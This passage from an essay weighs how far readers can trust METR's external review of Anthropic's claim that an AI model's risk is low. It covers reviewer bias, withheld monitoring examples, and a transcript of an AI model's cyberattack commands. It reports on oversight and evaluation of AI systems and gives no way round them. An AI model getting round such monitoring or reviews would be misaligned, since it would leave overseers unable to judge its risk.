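If these ties influence METR, they should make it kinder to Anthropic, so they weaken its agreement more than its criticism. For example, a reviewer with friends at a company might accept the company's conclusion with probability 0.9 if it was right and 0.75 if it was wrong, which gives the acceptance a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The same reviewer might call the evidence inadequate with probability 0.4 if it was inadequate and 0.05 if it was adequate, which gives the criticism a ratio of 8. On these invented numbers,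 a reader should give METR's complaint about the evidence much more weight than its agreement that the risk was low.

METR may also have a bias in the other direction. People who choose to work on the dangers of AI may be quick to find a safety argument inadequate, just as alignment researchers may be quick to expect a takeover. Readers who suspect both biases can't simply adjust METR's verdict up or down, so they have to look at its reasons. Some are easy to assess, such as the objection that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no", but the objection to Anthropic's monitoring is harder to assess because it depends on the withheld examples.

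Gyges is right that METR, unlike a bank regulator, has no power to make Anthropic do anything. METR doesn't need that power to help readers judge whether Anthropic's claim is well supported, but it does need to report reliably on what it finds. The critical reviews that METR published in October and November, after Gyges wrote, are some evidence that it can do so. They are not conclusive, because Anthropic could have vetoed the October review and readers would never see a review that a company had suppressed.

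### When evidence replaces authority

Publishing evidence frees readers from relying on authority only if they can understand it and have reason to think it wasn't selected to support the claim. A reviewer's claim that a survey answer was miscounted meets both conditions if the full results are public, because anyone can recount the answers without relying on the reviewer's reputation.

A transcript of a cyberattack is different, because most people can't tell whether an AI model's commands were reckless or routine. They still need an expert, but they can choose one who is independent of Anthropic. The signers of the November statement that called Anthropic unsafe can study the transcript as easily as the company's admirers can. If experts on both sides interpret it the same way, a layperson has much better grounds for accepting that interpretation than one reviewer's word would provide.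 If the experts disagree, they can at least point to the lines in dispute.

When only a chosen reviewer can see the evidence, readers rely on the reviewer instead of the company. This is usually an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a low rating than Anthropic does. But people who doubt the reviewer then want someone to check it, and Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to look for conflicts of interest. The firm could find out who has worked, lived or invested with whom, which is easier to establish than whether an AI model is misaligned. It could not judge whether METR had interpreted the withheld examples correctly. Only another technical reviewer could do that, and Anthropic would again decide what that reviewer could see.
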